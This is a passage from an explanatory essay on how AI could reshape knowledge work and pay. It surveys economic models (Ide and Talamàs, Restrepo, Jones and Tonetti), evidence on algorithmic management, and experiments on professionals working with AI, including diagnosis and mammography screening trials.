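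If the solver with knowledge of 0.9 replaces her four workers with four of these agents, the team still produces 3.6. The agents cost 4 × 0.5 = 2, so she keeps 1.6. The Google engineers who now supervise teams of coding agents are in roughly her position.

The effect on everyone else depends on how many problems the AI can solve. Ide and Talamàs call AI "basic" if it can solve as many as people who were workers before AI arrived, and "advanced" if it can solve as many as people who were solvers. The table applies their formulas to an economy in which people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the helping cost is 0.5. The dividing line between workers and solvers is then 0.76. In this example, basic AI can solve 50% of problems and advanced AI can solve 85%. Pay is in units of output.

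| Problems the person can solve | Before AI | Basic, autonomous | Basic, only advises | Advanced, autonomous | Advanced, only advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 1.14 | 1.60 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| All | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 2.00 | 1.24 |
| Average pay | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

A person who can't solve anything still earns something, because she has the time to take on projects and can ask for help with all of them.

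### When AI can work alone

Basic autonomous AI helps experts, who get cheap workers, but hurts people whose knowledge is close to the AI's. Someone with knowledge of 0.5 earned 0.62 before the AI was available, but no firm will pay her more than 0.50 when it can rent an equivalent AI for that amount.

The least knowledgeable people lose because the best solvers now supervise AI and no longer have time to help people. In the example, everyone with knowledge above 0.77 makes this switch. People between 0.58 and 0.76, who used to be workers, become solvers for the remaining human workers. Someone who can't solve anything used to get help from a person who could solve 76% of problems, and now gets it from a person who can solve 58%. Her new solver takes a slightly smaller share of the team's output, but not by enough to make up for the worse help, so her pay falls from 0.36 to 0.29.

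People who move up from worker to solver can earn less than before. In this example, a person with knowledge of 0.6 makes that move, and her pay falls from 0.69 to 0.62. About two-thirds of people earn less, although average pay rises by 7%.

The least knowledgeable workers do better as AI improves, and Ide and Talamàs show that they start to gain while AI is still basic. In the example, this happens once AI can solve about 71% of problems.

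Advanced autonomous AI moves people in the opposite direction, from solving into routine work. The least knowledgeable people now get help from AI that can solve more problems than many of their old solvers could, and their pay rises from 0.36 to 0.43. People who can solve everything also gain, because they supervise AI that rarely needs their help. Those in between can lose. The person with knowledge of 0.9 gained a lot from basic AI, but advanced AI can solve 85% of problems, nearly as many as she can, and her pay falls below what it was before AI. People who can solve exactly the same share of problems as the AI always lose, whether it is basic or advanced.

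The same AI can therefore be basic in one country and advanced in another, because becoming a solver takes more knowledge where people know more or can communicate more easily.

As evidence of such reorganisation, Ide and Talamàs cite a 2022 survey of merger lawyers, in which AI took over document review and junior lawyers moved on to client work and legal analysis. They also cite a study of investment banks in which junior analysts grew more distant from senior partners as AI took over work that used to involve the juniors. Both cases fit the predictions for basic AI, but Ide and Talamàs call this evidence anecdotal. Neither case tests the prediction about pay, which sets this model apart from the others.

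### When AI can only advise

AI that can't take on projects earns nothing by itself. Some computing power stands idle, so the price of computing power falls to zero. A person who can't solve anything alone gets free advice from an AI with knowledge of 0.5, solves half of her problems, and keeps the whole output. Her pay rises to 0.50, compared with 0.29 if the same AI could work alone.

Experts do worse with non-autonomous AI than with autonomous AI, because nobody does routine work for them cheaply and the AI competes with them as an adviser. Basic non-autonomous AI lowers the pay of a person with knowledge of 0.9 from 1.14 to 1.03. Many people with mid-level knowledge don't use the AI. Firms in the model have only two layers, so a worker can ask for help only once, and someone whose knowledge is close to the AI's does better to ask a person. If the AI's knowledge is too limited, nobody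 uses it.

With advanced non-autonomous AI, almost three-quarters of people in the example rely on it and earn 0.85 each, which is more than they earned before. Their own knowledge no longer affects their earnings, as long as it is well below the AI's.

### Output and equality

Ide and Talamàs conclude that regulators face a trade-off between output and equality. Total output is always higher with autonomous AI, because no computing power goes unused, but the benefits go mainly to the most knowledgeable people. A rule that AI may only advise would reduce both output and inequality.

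Output in this model, however, includes the income of whoever owns the computing power. The bottom row of the table excludes that income, and the comparison then depends on how good the AI is. With basic AI, average pay is 0.74 if AI can work alone and 0.71 if it can only advise. With advanced AI, it is 0.71 if AI can work alone and 0.87 if it can only advise, because workers no longer have to pay for the advice. Limiting autonomy would therefore lower average pay slightly with basic AI and raise it by more than a fifth with advanced AI. The owners of computing power would bear the loss of output. Governments could instead allow autonomous AI and tax those owners, but the model has no taxes, so it can't show which policy would leave workers better off.

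A single country may have little choice about whether AI works alone. Ide and Talamàs extend the model to a rich and a poorer region that trade in knowledge work in *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work*. When they presented this research in May 2025, they said that only countries where the computing power is located can meaningfully regulate AI's autonomy.

### Studies that seem to contradict each other

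Several experiments have found that AI helps novices most, while some studies of hiring have found that firms want fewer of them. Ide and Talamàs attribute the difference to whether AI works autonomously. In the experiments, AI helped people who kept their jobs. For hiring, they cite a study of job postings by Berger and colleagues, which found that openings for entry-level office jobs fell after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while openings for executives rose. They infer that firms regard AI as a basic co-worker.

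Customer support uses both AI that assists workers and AI that works alone. One of the experiments tested an assistant that helped human agents with customers' enquiries in real time. Klarna, a payments company, used OpenAI's models to automate the work of more than 700 such agents. Studying only the assistant would give a manager little idea of what happens to staff if the company automates their work as Klarna did.

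The explanation fits the hiring data less well. The ChatGPT of 2022 answered questions but could not carry out a project by itself, so it was closer to the model's non-autonomous AI. Firms may have expected it to do more than it could. But on the task view, a tool that only advises can also reduce hiring if demand doesn't grow enough. The experiments also measured how well people worked rather than what they earned, and the two don't always change together. When they presented the paper in November 2025, Ide and Talamàs asked researchers to record how autonomous the AI was in each study, which would help separate these explanations.

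### What the model leaves out

Autor describes the model to his students as "Formally elegant, profoundly reductive / impoverished, relevance unclear". He suggests that autonomy matters more for what people learn than for what they produce now. Ide (2025) presents a separate model of this learning in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*.

One of the model's simplifying assumptions is that there are always more projects worth doing at the same price, as if clients would buy any number of the consultant's reports without the price falling. This is why nobody in the model loses a job, even to AI that knows more. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, asks what happens if computing power becomes so plentiful that AI runs out of projects. The price of computing power then falls to zero, even if AI can work alone. In that case, people who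 know no more than the AI stop working, and if the AI knows more than nearly everyone, humans contribute almost nothing, which he calls "Full dystopia (or utopia?)". If AI can only advise, everyone works with it and wages converge, so whether AI can work alone matters most when computing power is cheapest.

Ide and Talamàs had reached the same result about unemployment in an appendix. In that version, the most knowledgeable people still handle the problems that AI can't solve. The solver in the team from the worked example would keep her 1.6, but the other 2 would go to whoever controlled the projects, because computing power would be free. The model doesn't explain where projects come from, so it doesn't identify who would control them. For the same reason, it leaves out opportunity judgement, which on the judgement view is a large part of what senior people contribute.

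The model also assumes that workers, human or AI, know when they are stuck. Language models often give a wrong answer with no sign of doubt. If her AI agents did this, the solver would have to check all their projects instead of only the half they couldn't solve. If each check took as long as answering a question, she could supervise two agents rather than four. They would produce 1.8 and cost 1, leaving her 0.8, which is less than the 0.9 she could produce alone. Basic autonomous AI would be no use to her until it got better at recognising its own failures or she found a quicker way to check.

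In the model, an unsolved problem also does no harm beyond the lost output. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, instead count the risk of unreliable work, legal breaches and damage to the firm's reputation as part of an AI agent's cost. With these risks included, an agent can cost more than a person even if it is cheaper to run.

Knowledge in the model has only one dimension, so anyone who knows more than the AI can solve every problem that it can. But a lawyer may be worse than AI at finding precedents and better at reading a witness. Ide and Talamàs address this objection in *The Turing Valley* (2024, revised July 2026), where knowledge has two dimensions and AI is better than people in one and worse in the other. The AI tries each problem and passes those it can't solve to a person, who spends a full unit of time on each. Her pay equals the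 share of those problems that she solves.

Suppose that, out of 100 problems, a worker and an AI can both solve 10, only the worker can solve 30, only the AI can solve 40, and neither can solve the other 20. The AI passes her the 50 it can't solve, and she solves 30 of them, so she earns 0.60. Working alone, she would earn 0.40. If the AI learns to solve 5 of the 30 that only she could solve and 15 of the 20 that neither could, it passes her only 30, and she solves 25. Her pay rises to 0.83, even though there are fewer problems that only she can solve, because she spends less time on problems she can't solve. If the AI instead learns to solve 15 of her 30 and 5 of the 20, she solves 15 of the 30 it passes her, and her pay falls to 0.50.

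This favourable outcome disappears if she can build on the AI's unfinished work. She could then have solved those 15 difficult problems with its help from the start, earning 0.90, and the AI's improvement would reduce her pay to 0.83. So the better people and AI are at combining their knowledge, the more people earn at first, and the more they can lose when AI improves at what they do best. But everyone in this version has the same knowledge, so it can't show whether novices or experts gain. It answers the objection only for the level of pay and doesn't test the original claims about inequality.

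Ide and Talamàs argue that all AI agents would have the same knowledge because firms can run any model on rented computing power and will choose the best one. Firms would use a weaker model only if it needed much less computing power. This is reasonable for competition between similar models, but small, cheap models exist alongside large ones. A firm could have a small model attempt the projects and pass those it can't complete to a large one. AI would then fill both layers of the hierarchy, which the original economic model rules out.

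In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) put more emphasis on the fact that people differ from one another while copies of an AI model don't. In their example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. The formula that combines the two scores gives more weight to the lower one, so each person scores 1.8 alone, but together they score 5. An AI that scored 3 at both skills would do better than either person alone but worse than the pair.

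They also treat coordination as a separate ability, which determines how large a firm can grow before it becomes less productive. In their illustration, specialists earn 4.15 and coordinators 2.41 without AI. When AI surpasses everyone at coding and writing but is still a mediocre coordinator, pay falls to 0.39 for specialists and 0.48 for coordinators. Coordinators then earn more than specialists because they make the AI agents more productive. If AI becomes very good at coordinating while its other skills stay modest, some coordinators lose their jobs but no specialists do.

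## The substitution view: deciding can be automated too

Economists who hold the substitution view expect AI to replace people in every part of decision-making, including coordination. They treat choosing, assigning and checking as work like any other, which firms will automate once machines can do it more cheaply.

### Forecasts from the 1950s

The idea is almost as old as the business computer. In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published "Management in the 1980s" in the *Harvard Business Review*. They expected computers to change middle management most. According to the summary in Technology Decisions' *Management in the 2040s*, some middle management jobs would fall in status and others would move up into top management.

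Two years later Herbert Simon, who went on to win the Nobel prize in economics, wrote an essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. He thought machines would be technically able to do any job in an organisation by then, including a manager's. He still expected firms to employ people, because people would be relatively better at some jobs than at others.

Instead, firms hired middle managers in large numbers for the next twenty years. The management writer Peter Drucker remarked in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization* that "very few predictions have been disproven so fast and so completely". Later studies found that computers reduced the number of middle managers in some firms and increased it in others.

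This history is a good reason to distrust any predicted date for automated management. It is weaker evidence that management will never be automated, because computers of that period could do little beyond routine tasks.

### Algorithmic management

Software eventually took over some of the manager's work. *Algorithmic management* means using software to do part or all of the coordinating, such as allocating work, monitoring it and rating workers. Ride-hailing apps are one example. Another is a warehouse system that assigns a worker the next item to fetch and records how long it took.

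The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers. In the United States, 90% said their firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share averaged 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40% in Japan. These figures are high partly because the definition covers 15 kinds of tool, including software that records working time, whether or not they use AI. In the four European countries, 69% of firms had tools that give instructions, but only 35% had tools that evaluate workers.

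A survey of workers gives lower figures. In 2024 and 2025, software set the schedules of 24% of EU workers and allocated tasks to 21%, according to *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). In a study of European workplaces, the European Parliament's research service found that most current systems help a human manager decide rather than replace her, though they often make the work more intense (EPRS, 2025).

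Software gives directions most often to industrial operators and least often to managers, professionals and people in elementary jobs. But Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) reports that online platforms also manage skilled freelancers this way, including software developers and teachers. Three-quarters of the platform workers in that survey reported constant time tracking and half reported screen surveillance, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026).

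Using the same EU data, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that workers under algorithmic management have less autonomy, find it harder to take breaks and feel more stress. The link is strongest where software sets the tasks and the pace. In *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), Mariscal de Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias found such effects almost only in central and eastern Europe, and they attribute the near absence of effects elsewhere to labour market institutions. These are correlations, and firms may well install such software where they already controlled people closely.

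The surveys provide little evidence about skill or pay. Ride-hailing provides better evidence, but it combined digital maps with software that replaced the dispatcher. Many taxi drivers already took instructions from a dispatcher, so the maps probably explain more of the fall in drivers' relative pay than the switch from dispatchers to software does.

Managers who use these tools don't say their role is shrinking. In the OECD survey, 60% said they needed more analytical skill because of the software, against 3% who needed less, and 60% said their decisions had improved. But the survey reached only people who were still managers, so it can't show how many management jobs the software eliminated. Assigning and checking work is also easiest to automate when anyone can see whether the work is done, as with a taxi ride. It is harder to tell whether a consultant's report answers the client's question.

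### When computing power can do every task

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) extends the task model to an economy in which machines can do everything. He assumes that researchers develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a technology for turning computing power into any kind of useful work without human guidance. Every task then takes a finite amount of computing power, and the economy's stock of computing power keeps growing.

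Restrepo separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Output can't grow indefinitely unless the supply of bottleneck work grows too, or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, advancing science and making decisions. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests hospitality, literature, judicial work and perhaps the work of academic economists as examples.

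If machines do everything except decide, each decision becomes more valuable as computing power grows, because more output depends on it. On the judgement view, decision-makers' pay should therefore rise. In Restrepo's model, this rise in value also causes them to lose their monopoly on deciding, because a valuable enough decision justifies using whatever finite amount of computing power is needed to automate it.

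Restrepo argues that it would be worth using some computing power for decisions, even if machines were relatively better at execution. He is answering the objection that people and machines should specialise, as countries do when they trade, with people deciding and machines executing. Under that division, he replies, the supply of human work would stay fixed while the machines' output grew. He compares the result to a world with abundant bread and no wine, where it would make sense to move some computing power from bread to wine.

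Autor gives his students a simplified version of the wage equations. While some necessary tasks still need people, a group's wage is

w = a × Y / L

Y is the economy's output, L is the labour the group supplies, and a is the share of bottleneck work that only this group can do. If output doubles while a and L stay the same, the wage doubles.

Once computing power can do every task, the wage becomes

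w = p × c

Here c is the computing power needed to reproduce an hour of the person's work, and p is the output that one more unit of computing power would produce. Total output no longer appears in the formula. An employer will pay a person only what it would cost to use computing power instead.

Suppose 100 people work in an economy where reproducing each person's work takes 300 units of computing power, and each unit of computing power produces 0.01 units of output. The wage is 3 units of output, no matter how much computing power there is.

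| Units of computing power | Total output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400 | 3 | 75% |
| 1 million | 10,300 | 3 | 3% |
| 100 million | 1,000,300 | 3 | 0.03% |

The paper's title refers to the result in the last row, where half of the workers could stay home and output would fall by only 0.015%.

People who can do several tasks choose the one that saves the most computing power. If an hour of drafting takes 100 units of computing power to reproduce, an hour of checking takes 200 and an hour with a client takes 300, the consultant should spend all her time with clients. Deciding would set her pay only if it took more computing power per hour to reproduce than anything else she could do, and nothing in the model implies that it would.

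Her pay could still rise a great deal beforehand. If the technology improves in jumps and computing power is plentiful, people who do the last tasks that machines can't do earn a large premium, which vanishes when AI can do those tasks too. If computing power is scarce, firms automate more gradually and pay adjusts smoothly. A rise in the pay of people who make decisions is therefore consistent with both the judgement view and the substitution view.

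### Whether workers would gain

Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high with AGI as without it, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. If they would earn more there, competition for their labour outside should raise their pay to match.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, find this much less certain. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power, so his result doesn't show that workers gain when today's partial automation becomes full automation. They also worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their labour is worth. Restrepo himself notes that a zone without AGI would have to compete for scarce resources such as land and energy. Even if total wages rise, a particular group's pay can fall.

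It is also unclear how soon computing power would become abundant. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21, which makes them equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, far fewer than the world's workforce. But an AI may need far less computation than a brain to do a particular job. In that case c is smaller, so replacement comes sooner and the person's eventual wage is lower.

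Thompson and colleagues point out that machines can remain too expensive long after they become capable. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that people would remain cheaper for some of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, two economists at Stanford, also use a task model, but they emphasise how much a few unautomated tasks can hold back the rest. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti treat tasks as weak links in a chain. If machines do one set of tasks in unlimited quantities and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

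Y′ / Y = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Y is output before the change, Y′ is output after it, and s is the share of income that went to those tasks before the change. The elasticity σ, like λ in the earlier wage equation, measures how easily other tasks can substitute for one another.

The earlier figure of about 2% for unlimited free software comes from this formula. With s at 0.02 and σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1, and the factor is 1 / 0.98, or about 1.02. The arithmetic is the same as for a journey on which a leg that took 2% of the time becomes instantaneous. The journey still takes 98% as long, so the traveller can make about 2% more journeys.

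The gains depend heavily on the elasticity, especially when the automated share is large. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does a third of the economy's work, roughly the share they assume is cognitive labour.

| Elasticity (σ) | Gain from automating software (2% of output) | Gain from automating cognitive labour (a third of output) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

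At an elasticity of 1, the gain is infinite. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, based on estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. They also note that the share of income paid for computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3% since 2000, although computing power has grown enormously. We would expect this fall if computers and other inputs were poor substitutes.

But the calculation leaves out a good deal, since free software would presumably also help firms automate other tasks and speed up research. Jones and Tonetti include such feedback in a second model, where automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, and every task is eventually automated,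 income becomes infinite by about 2060.

Neither scenario is a firm forecast. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. By those estimates, machines across private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at their respective tasks. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

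### Whether any necessary task stays human

Restrepo and the weak-link economists disagree more about how many tasks machines will eventually do, and when, than about the mechanism. If machines do all the necessary tasks, labour's share of income falls towards zero. If people permanently keep even a small part of the necessary work, the automated tasks become so cheap that nearly all income eventually goes to labour. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at their remaining tasks, which is put at 0.5% a year.

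Economic statistics may not show soon whether machines will eventually do every task. When Jones and Tonetti base their model on the private business sector, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether that happens or people permanently keep 3% of tasks.

Even if a weak link is never automated, it need not be a decision. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may do for several decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. Only the negotiation looks much like the decision role. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies Restrepo's model so that physical work costs more to automate. Labour can then keep a positive share of income even if machines do all the cognitive work, so the remaining jobs might go to electricians rather than the consultants who once supervised projects.

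Others expect deciding to be the bottleneck. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that the cost of human verification, rather than the cost of automation, will limit growth. On this account, people will still be needed to set goals, check results and take on liability.

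This is a fair description of many workplaces now, but it doesn't establish a permanent limit. If checking is expensive because machines do it badly, better machines will make it cheaper. Restrepo would treat verification as one more task with a high but finite computing cost. To refute him, a critic would have to show that machines can't do some part of choosing or checking at any cost, or that using them for it will stay too expensive over any period that matters.

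### Legal and social reasons to keep a person

People may also keep making decisions that machines could make better. European rules on platform work, for example, require a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker, even though software can close an account. The reason is that someone should answer for the decision, which remains true when the software improves.

If the law required people to make the decisions, the first wage equation could still apply to them, because output couldn't expand without them. Their gain would depend on how many of them the law required and how many people qualified. Competition would hold down their pay if any adult could sign, but if only holders of a scarce licence could, their pay might rise with output for as long as the rule lasted.

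Such rules can also leave a person responsible for decisions she doesn't understand, in which case she satisfies the rule but contributes little judgement. In the OECD survey, 28% of managers who used algorithmic management said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they couldn't follow the software's logic.

Customers may prefer a human, but Restrepo argues that enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best therapists in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was always available. Thompson and colleagues give sport as a counterexample, because people pay to see human effort, which a machine could not offer however well it played. In the slides for *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo accepts that some work has this kind of cultural value, but doubts that such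 work could hold back the economy or support rising wages for more than a few people.

Sport is a poor model for most professional decisions, because clients usually care more about getting the right advice than about watching a person work it out. They may still want a person they can hold responsible or trust with a secret. But if machines working alone diagnosed better than doctors using them, a rule that keeps doctors in charge of diagnosis would become harder to defend. Experiments have begun to test whether they do.

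## Experiments on whether people still add judgement to AI's work

On the judgement view, a professional who checks or directs an AI should get better results than the AI alone, because she knows how serious each mistake would be and notices opportunities the AI misses. These skills should become more valuable as the AI improves. On the substitution view, her contribution should shrink as the AI improves, until she only approves work that was already right or makes it worse by changing it.

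To test these predictions, researchers have to measure how well the person does alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well they do together. Many experiments don't measure the AI alone. If a doctor gets 70% of diagnoses right by herself and 80% with an AI, the AI has helped her. But if the AI alone would have got 85% right, the hospital would make fewer mistakes by using only the AI.

Whether she improves on the AI depends on which answers she changes. Suppose the AI gets 80 of 100 cases right, and she corrects half of its 20 mistakes. She then breaks even if she spoils 10 of the 80 correct answers, or one in eight. If the AI gets 95 cases right and she again corrects half of its mistakes, she breaks even if she spoils one correct answer in 38. In general, she improves on the AI only if

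y / x > a / (1 − a)

Here a is the share of cases the AI gets right, y is the chance that she corrects a wrong answer, and x is the chance that she spoils a right one. The right-hand side is 4 when the AI is 80% accurate and 19 when it is 95% accurate, so a person must be much better at telling right answers from wrong ones to improve on the more accurate AI. The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If some do far more harm than others, she may be worth employing even if she lowers the AI's overall accuracy.

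### Writing and solving business problems

In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published an experiment in which 453 university-educated professionals did writing tasks typical of their occupations. With ChatGPT, the average time fell from 27 minutes to 17, and the average grade rose from 3.8 to 4.5 out of 7. People who had done badly on an earlier task without ChatGPT gained the most.

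Noy and Zhang also tested what people added to the AI's text. A third of the participants who had ChatGPT said they submitted its first answer unedited. Another 53% said they edited it, but they stayed active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text. Those who stayed active longer didn't get better grades. Evaluators also graded ChatGPT's raw output, and the people who used ChatGPT scored no higher on average.

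The editing therefore had no measurable value, even though the participants were experienced professionals and the AI was much weaker than today's. Noy and Zhang thought it unclear whether this meant ChatGPT would displace workers or augment them. However, the tasks were short and the instructions specified what to write, so participants had little chance to use knowledge of a particular client or employer.

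The customer-support experiment by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond took place in a real workplace. According to the summary in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), 5,172 support agents resolved 15% more issues an hour with an AI assistant. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30% to 34%, and the most experienced gained little. These figures compare agents with and without the assistant, so they don't show how many issues the assistant could have resolved alone.

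Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar pattern among 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that AI handled well, the weaker half improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%. But Caosun and Aral point out in *The Augmentation Trap* (2026) that consultants who had learned to rely on the tool ended up worse off than those without it.

Employers had already selected the workers in these experiments, which made them fairly similar to each other. To include people with a wider range of education, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025, 520 of whom had completed less than half of a degree or other post-school course, or had never started one. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem and had to study several documents, find the cause and propose a solution. A randomly chosen group could use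 an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1. The best answers earned about $18, more than fifteen hours' pay at the local minimum wage.

Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group, but with AI it scored only 0.139 higher. The less educated group gained 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group 0.834, so less educated people with AI did considerably better than more educated people without it. Besides writing better, the less educated group became almost as likely as the more educated group to identify the cause of the problem, which is closer to diagnosis than to drafting.

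Of the people who used the assistant, 64% pasted a complete AI-written text into their answer. More educated people did this less often and gave the assistant more detailed instructions. Differences in how people used the assistant accounted for about half of the variation in their scores. This suggests that people may contribute more by specifying the work than by editing it afterwards. However, the evidence is only correlational, and people who give good instructions may be better at the task anyway.

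The assistant closed most of the gap between less and more educated people in the work they could produce, but much less of the gap in their understanding. In a follow-up exercise without AI, less educated people who had used the assistant still scored 0.2 standard deviations below more educated people who had used it.

Caosun and Aral's model gives a way to measure how much a worker's own skill still matters. A worker with skill S produces S without AI. If she uses AI for everything, she produces

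α + βS − γ

The tool contributes α no matter who uses it, and β is the extra value it creates for each unit of the user's skill. The last term, γ, reflects diminishing gains, because people hand over the easiest work first. Two workers whose output differs by 1 without AI differ by β with it. If education is a fair measure of skill, the Argentine results imply that β is at most about 0.25, because the gap shrank to a quarter of its original size. Caosun and Aral expect β to be low in template-based drafting and high in client strategy, where experienced workers know what to ask.

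An experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs supports the second part of this. Cruces and colleagues report that an AI business assistant had no significant effect on average revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained, while those who had been doing badly lost. The entrepreneurs had no assigned problem, so they had to decide what to ask, which advice to follow and how much money to risk on it. The advice seems to have helped only those who already made such decisions well. This fits the judgement view better than the Argentine result does, although a more capable AI might give advice that is harder to misuse.

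### Doctors who overrule a better diagnosis

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 studies of people working with AI. According to Caosun and Aral's summary, people and AI together did worse at making decisions than the better of the two would have done alone, but did better at creating content. This comparison is demanding, because a team can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. But it is the right comparison for the dispute about judgement, because an employer who has the AI can use it without the person.

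The best-known medical trial shows the same problem, though the studies are old by the standards of AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed research on doctors who use AI and found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, doctors scored 74% with their usual resources and 76% when they could also use GPT-4, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

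The physicians therefore scored 16 points lower than the tool they were using. They must have ignored good suggestions or never obtained them, because copying GPT-4's answers would have raised their scores. The trial used written case descriptions, in which someone had already collected and selected the relevant facts. A doctor with a real patient has to do that herself, so the trial did not test a part of the job where she might do better than the AI.

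Doctors can also trust AI too much. In another trial in the review, physicians who had been taught how AI works still followed its wrong advice. Doctors who are warned that AI makes mistakes still have to work out which of its answers are wrong.

Reader bias can also change which mistakes people make. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a 2024 experiment, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. With AI, they found 284 cancers instead of 307 and correctly cleared 326 healthy women instead of 255. Their overall accuracy rose from 74% to 80% because the 71 fewer false alarms outnumbered the 23 additional missed cancers.

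That exchange is worthwhile only if a missed cancer is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm, and few patients would accept that valuation. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, the same changes in error rates would prevent hundreds of false alarms for each additional cancer missed, and the choice would be harder. Somebody has to use payoff judgement to decide how bad each mistake is, because the accuracy figure doesn't measure that.

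### The Swedish mammography trial

People and AI have more to gain from working together if they make different mistakes. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared the two on 249,402 past screenings in Denmark. The researchers set the AI to catch about as many cancers overall as the first radiologist to read each scan. The AI found fewer of the cancers that screening had detected (1,166, compared with the radiologists' 1,252) but more of those that surfaced later, between screenings (126, compared with 39).

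The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. It also gave the radiologists advice on what they saw.

Sánchez sets out the results:

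| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the result showed that AI had not made this outcome worse. None of the published analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or whether the extra detections led to unnecessary treatment.

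This trial is stronger evidence than the experiments with written cases, because radiologists were making real decisions about real patients. The software took over the assigning part of the decision role by choosing how many people would look at each scan, but radiologists still read every scan. The trial shows that this division of work is better than two radiologists without AI, but it had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show how much the remaining radiologist added.

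Making scans cheaper to read doesn't increase the number of women due for screening, so a programme that adopts the software needs fewer hours from radiologists unless it gives them other work.

The point at which people see the AI's answer may also matter. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results. Any scan with a high enough AI risk score went to a group discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Adding the AI as an independent third reader worked better than conventional reading by two radiologists. This design kept the AI from influencing the radiologists' first impressions and required them to discuss its warnings before dismissing them.

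For some narrow decisions, AI already works without a specialist. Sánchez describes a trial of software that looks for eye damage in people with diabetes, in which no specialist checked the results at the clinic. Among 900 patients, the software detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the condition. Both rates met the targets set with the US regulator.

### AI that chooses the questions and tests

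Microsoft's MAI-DxO takes over more of the doctor's decisions. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the software simulates a panel of clinical experts. It decides what to ask about the patient's history and which tests to order, then revises its plans as results arrive.

A study published in *Science* in October 2026 tested MAI-DxO on 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the complex cases, while physicians diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

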